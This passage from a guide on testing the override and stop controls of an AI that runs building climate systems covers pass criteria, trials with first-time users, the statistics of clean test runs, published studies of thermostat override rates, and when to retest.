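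A test should count as a pass only if it stops the AI's control of every actuator. If it misses just one of the office's 22, that one could be the fan that serves every room.

The tester should check the results at the equipment as well as on the screen. A damper may take a minute or two to finish moving after its command changes, so the tester should record when the command changed and when the damper stopped. The tester should start the stopwatch when someone decides to stop the AI, so that the measured time includes the walk to the button.

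Other controls need their own pass criteria. After revoking the AI's access, the operator should try its old login to confirm that it no longer works. The fan's hand-off-auto switch must work with the gateway unplugged. Only someone qualified to work on the fan should test its isolating switch, and the fire authority should agree to any test of the firefighters' panel.

### Someone who has never seen the system

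The installer knows where the button is, so a successful test by the installer is weak evidence of what a visitor would do. The owner should also recruit people who have never seen the system and give them problems without instructions, such as "This room is too cold" or "Stop the AI from controlling this floor". An observer should record how long they take, what they press first and whether they think they have succeeded. One task should be to stop a fan that smells of burning, to see whether anyone presses the AI pause button by mistake.

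People can easily miss information on a screen. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic thermostat changes in 63 Californian homes. Interviewers later spoke to nine participants, some of whom had received their first smart thermostat for the project. None of these new users reported seeing the notices that appeared on the thermostat and in its app about the changes.

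Watching one newcomer try the controls can reveal a bad label, but one person's success is weak evidence that others will succeed. If a quarter of visitors would fail a task, five testers would all succeed 24% of the time (0.75⁵), and eleven would all succeed only 4% of the time. Testers should include people who use a wheelchair, have poor eyesight or don't read the building's main language well.

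### What a clean run proves

Even if a control has never failed in testing, it may fail later. The number of successes needed to support a claim about its failure rate, p, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

where n is the number of independent trials, all successful, and 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a failure rate below 5%, n is 59. If the true rate were 5%, a run of 59 successes would happen only 4.8% of the time. For a rate below 1%, n is 299.

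After a single failure, the tester would need 93 trials in total, with no other failure, to support a failure rate below 5%. It is usually better to find the cause, fix it and start counting again.

The trials have to be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Pressing the same button 59 times in an afternoon doesn't meet this condition, because every press uses the same wiring, gateway and software. If the button fails only when a security certificate has expired, all 59 presses will succeed on any afternoon before the expiry date.

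Devices that look alike can also behave differently. Granderson and colleagues report that analytics software worked with several old controllers, but another old device did not accept its commands. They suspect that someone had disabled lower-priority commands to protect a memory chip that wears out when rewritten repeatedly. If one of the office's 20 field controllers had this fault, repeated tests of the other 19 would not reveal it.

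A rough correction for repeated trials is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of trials on each device and ρ measures how similar the results from one device are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Pressing each of the office's 20 room controls three times gives 60 trials. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 30 independent ones, and a clean run supports a failure rate below about 10%. At the same ρ, 59 presses of one button are worth about two trials, which support almost no claim at all.

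The office should therefore test every room control at least once under each condition. This covers all the controllers on the floor but doesn't show whether they will work on other days. The operator can also press the pause button once each working day, at different times, and check that the floor returns to its timetable. At that rate, 59 presses would take about 12 weeks and 299 would take about 14 months, by which time the supplier will probably have updated the software. Few operators can honestly claim a failure rate below 1% for the version they are running.

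### How often people overrule automation

Once the controls work, the owner can check whether people use them. The largest studies concern electricity companies that change customers' thermostats for a few hours to reduce demand. Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, found an override rate of 12.9% among 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* reports that roughly 15% of participants overrode each event in a Californian programme with 403 thermostats, also in 2019. But *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which uses data from ecobee thermostats, gives a rate of 35%.

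These studies differ on whether longer events lead to more overrides. Sarran and colleagues found that duration mattered, while the Californian study found similar behaviour regardless of length. Override counts can also miss people who act early. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) notes that people may turn up the heating before an event they expect.

A Canadian experiment found a much lower rate and helps explain it. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) offered households small payments for using less electricity during three-hour events. In 177 homes, the electricity company automatically turned down heating, water heaters or car chargers, and anyone could opt out by pressing a button in an app. People opted out only 4% of the time, counting each device at each event. Another 184 homes had the same equipment, but people there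 had to reduce their consumption themselves through the app.

Electricity use fell by 26.3% in the automatic group but by only 4.8% in the group that had to act. Most people seem to have kept whichever setting they started with. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence that people liked what the company did. It also includes water heaters and chargers, which people may not notice, and thermostats accounted for 90% of the opt-outs. All these households had agreed to take part, so others might object more often.

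Too many notices may make people less patient. In one of their spring trials, Bourg and colleagues changed thermostats every hour and notified people up to seven times per event. No thermostat completed all its changes on any test day. The researchers attribute this to the repeated notices, but mild weather may explain part of the result, because this brand of thermostat rejected changes only when it wasn't in cooling mode.

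People can see and hear office blinds move. Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), in *Building automation and perceived control*, monitored automatic blinds in 40 Dutch offices for five months. Users made 73.6% of the 3,433 adjustments. In most of the offices, someone had permanently switched off the automatic mode, so nearly every adjustment there would have been manual. People who switched it off rated their comfort slightly lower than those who kept it on.

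Giving people a temporary override seems to work better. *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* (Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues, 2023) studied 11 volunteers in an Italian office who could override the automatic blinds for 30 minutes at a time. They were more satisfied than when they controlled the blinds entirely by hand, though they complained more often about losing daylight and the view. They adjusted the blinds only two or three times a day in both cases. The group was small, and two of the researchers worked for a façade company.

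### What the growing facilities add

The report on *IOGRUCloud*, the climate system used at more than 30 indoor growing facilities, gives a reason to introduce AI gradually. The system has four levels of autonomy. At the first level it raises alerts, and at the second it recommends changes for an operator to approve. At the third it makes changes itself within limits, such as 2 °C either side of the planned temperature, and at the fourth it optimises the whole site. Facilities that tried to start at the third level met more resistance and "more frequent manual overrides" than those that built up to it over several weeks.

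The report does not give the number of facilities that did this or how often their staff intervened. Facilities were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow start, and the report's only author founded the company that sells the system. Drifting sensors were the main cause of poor control, so some overrides may have been sensible corrections that had little to do with trust.

Growing facilities also differ from homes and offices because their operators are paid to watch a crop, whereas a lodger may notice a problem only on waking up cold. At one site in Illinois, monitoring fell from 480 staff hours a month to 80. Overrides could fall at a site like that because fewer people are watching. A gradual start is still sensible for the office, where the optimiser could spend its first few weeks recommending setpoints to the operator.

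### Dead controls and forgotten overrides

None of these studies counted presses on wall controls that do nothing. A thermostat that isn't connected to the controller leaves no record of a press, and the person may give up after a few attempts. The acceptance test should find such controls before anyone relies on them. The building should also log presses that reach the controller but have no effect, because the count of overrides would otherwise omit them.

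Operators create the opposite problem when they forget to release an override. *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (Pritoni, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the faults that software can correct. In a case described by Granderson and colleagues, someone partly closed a cooling valve shortly after 2 pm, although the air was already too warm with the valve fully open. Software released the override, with an operator's approval, at about 9 am the next day.

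There is less evidence about how much energy these mistakes waste. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a power cut that cleared old overrides from a group of buildings. Their energy use then fell by 8% to 25%. This is a single case from a company that sells energy services, and restarting the equipment may have fixed other faults too.

Pritoni and colleagues deliberately created faults when they needed them to test the correction software. The office can do the same by leaving an override in place in one room and checking whether the operator gets a reminder at the end of the day. The software should ask for confirmation before releasing an override, because a technician may still be working on the equipment.

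### Reading the numbers

A count of overrides needs a comparison. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency* (2026) reports that the share of thermostats on "hold" instead of a schedule rose from 27% to 40% during an emergency in Michigan. The share also rose from 28% to 38% in comparison states with no emergency, so only about three points of Michigan's 13-point rise were specific to the state. Cold weather probably explains most of the rest.

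The office can make a similar comparison by alternating weeks with the AI and weeks on the timetable. If people override 12 rooms per 100 room-days with the AI and 10 without it, the AI accounts for only about two of the 12. The weeks need similar weather. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, based on about 5,000 US households, lists temperature, housing type and past overrides among the influences on override behaviour.

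People sometimes override the controls for reasons other than being too hot or cold. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, sent short surveys to people in 20 US homes, some straight after they had adjusted the thermostat. Of 220 answers about why people had changed something that might affect their comfort, 118 mentioned feeling too hot or cold. But 47% included at least one reason unrelated to temperature, such as wanting to hear a video call or to avoid complaints from the rest of the household.

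The override rate can also fall because people who often override are no longer counted. According to Bourg and colleagues, electricity companies remove customers who often opt out. Suppose 10 customers in 100 each override half of all events and the other 90 each override a tenth. The overall rate is 14%, but removing those 10 customers lowers it to 10% without making anyone more comfortable. For the same reason, an office should keep counting rooms where people have switched off the AI altogether.

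If few overrides are recorded, the operator can look into why by asking people whether they are comfortable, whether they can show how to overrule the AI, and what happened the last time they tried.

| What the operator finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides; people are comfortable and can use the control | Satisfaction | Leave the settings alone |
| Few overrides; people are uncomfortable and can't find the control | Ignorance | Show them, then see whether the count rises |
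| Few overrides; people are uncomfortable and have stopped trying | Resignation | Test the control, fix what it failed to change, and tell them |
| Many short overrides, spread across rooms and days | Healthy use | Keep the control easy to reach |
| Many overrides in the same room and direction | Poor control | Check the sensor and equipment, then the AI's settings |

Suppose people on the office floor, which has 20 rooms, make 42 overrides in a month of 21 working days. If 30 of those are requests for more heat in the same three rooms, those rooms probably have a fault, even though the floor's average of one override for every ten room-days sounds moderate. The other 17 rooms have only 12 overrides, or about one for every 30 room-days, which looks like healthy use.

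Sacramento's electricity company directly controlled the thermostats of 28,306 participants in its thermostat programme in 2025. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the company's surveys before and after the season, in which only 6% of these participants who responded said they were unlikely to stay in the programme. People who had already left or ignored the survey may have been less happy, so an office should also speak to people who don't reply.

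The shared house has too few people for percentages to mean much. Someone other than the account holder should ask the lodger about the heating, because a lodger may be reluctant to complain to the person who collects the rent.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the system that somebody tested. The following changes should trigger a new test.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New AI model or software version | The trials with the AI busy, its command limits, and the check for leftover commands |
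| New device or replacement controller | Every trial that involves it |
| New tenant, lodger or night guard | The newcomer's tasks, with that person |
| New gateway, network equipment or security certificate | The trials with the network up and down |
| Start of the heating or cooling season | A full day or night on fallback control |
| A stop control that failed in use | The whole test, after the repair |
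| Supplier plans to close a service | The whole test, with that service blocked |

Crowe and colleagues cite advice to recheck a building's existing equipment every three to five years. That is far too long for an AI whose supplier may change the model several times a year. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of each change. If it doesn't, the operator should do monthly repeats of the trials that are run while the AI is busy. The whole test is worth repeating once a year, even if nothing appears to have changed.

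When a supplier announces that it will close a service, the household or operator should, as soon as possible, block the service for a day while someone is there to watch. The trial will show which buttons, schedules and locks depend on the service. If the heating fails, they can unblock the service that evening and still have time to replace the thermostat before the closing date.
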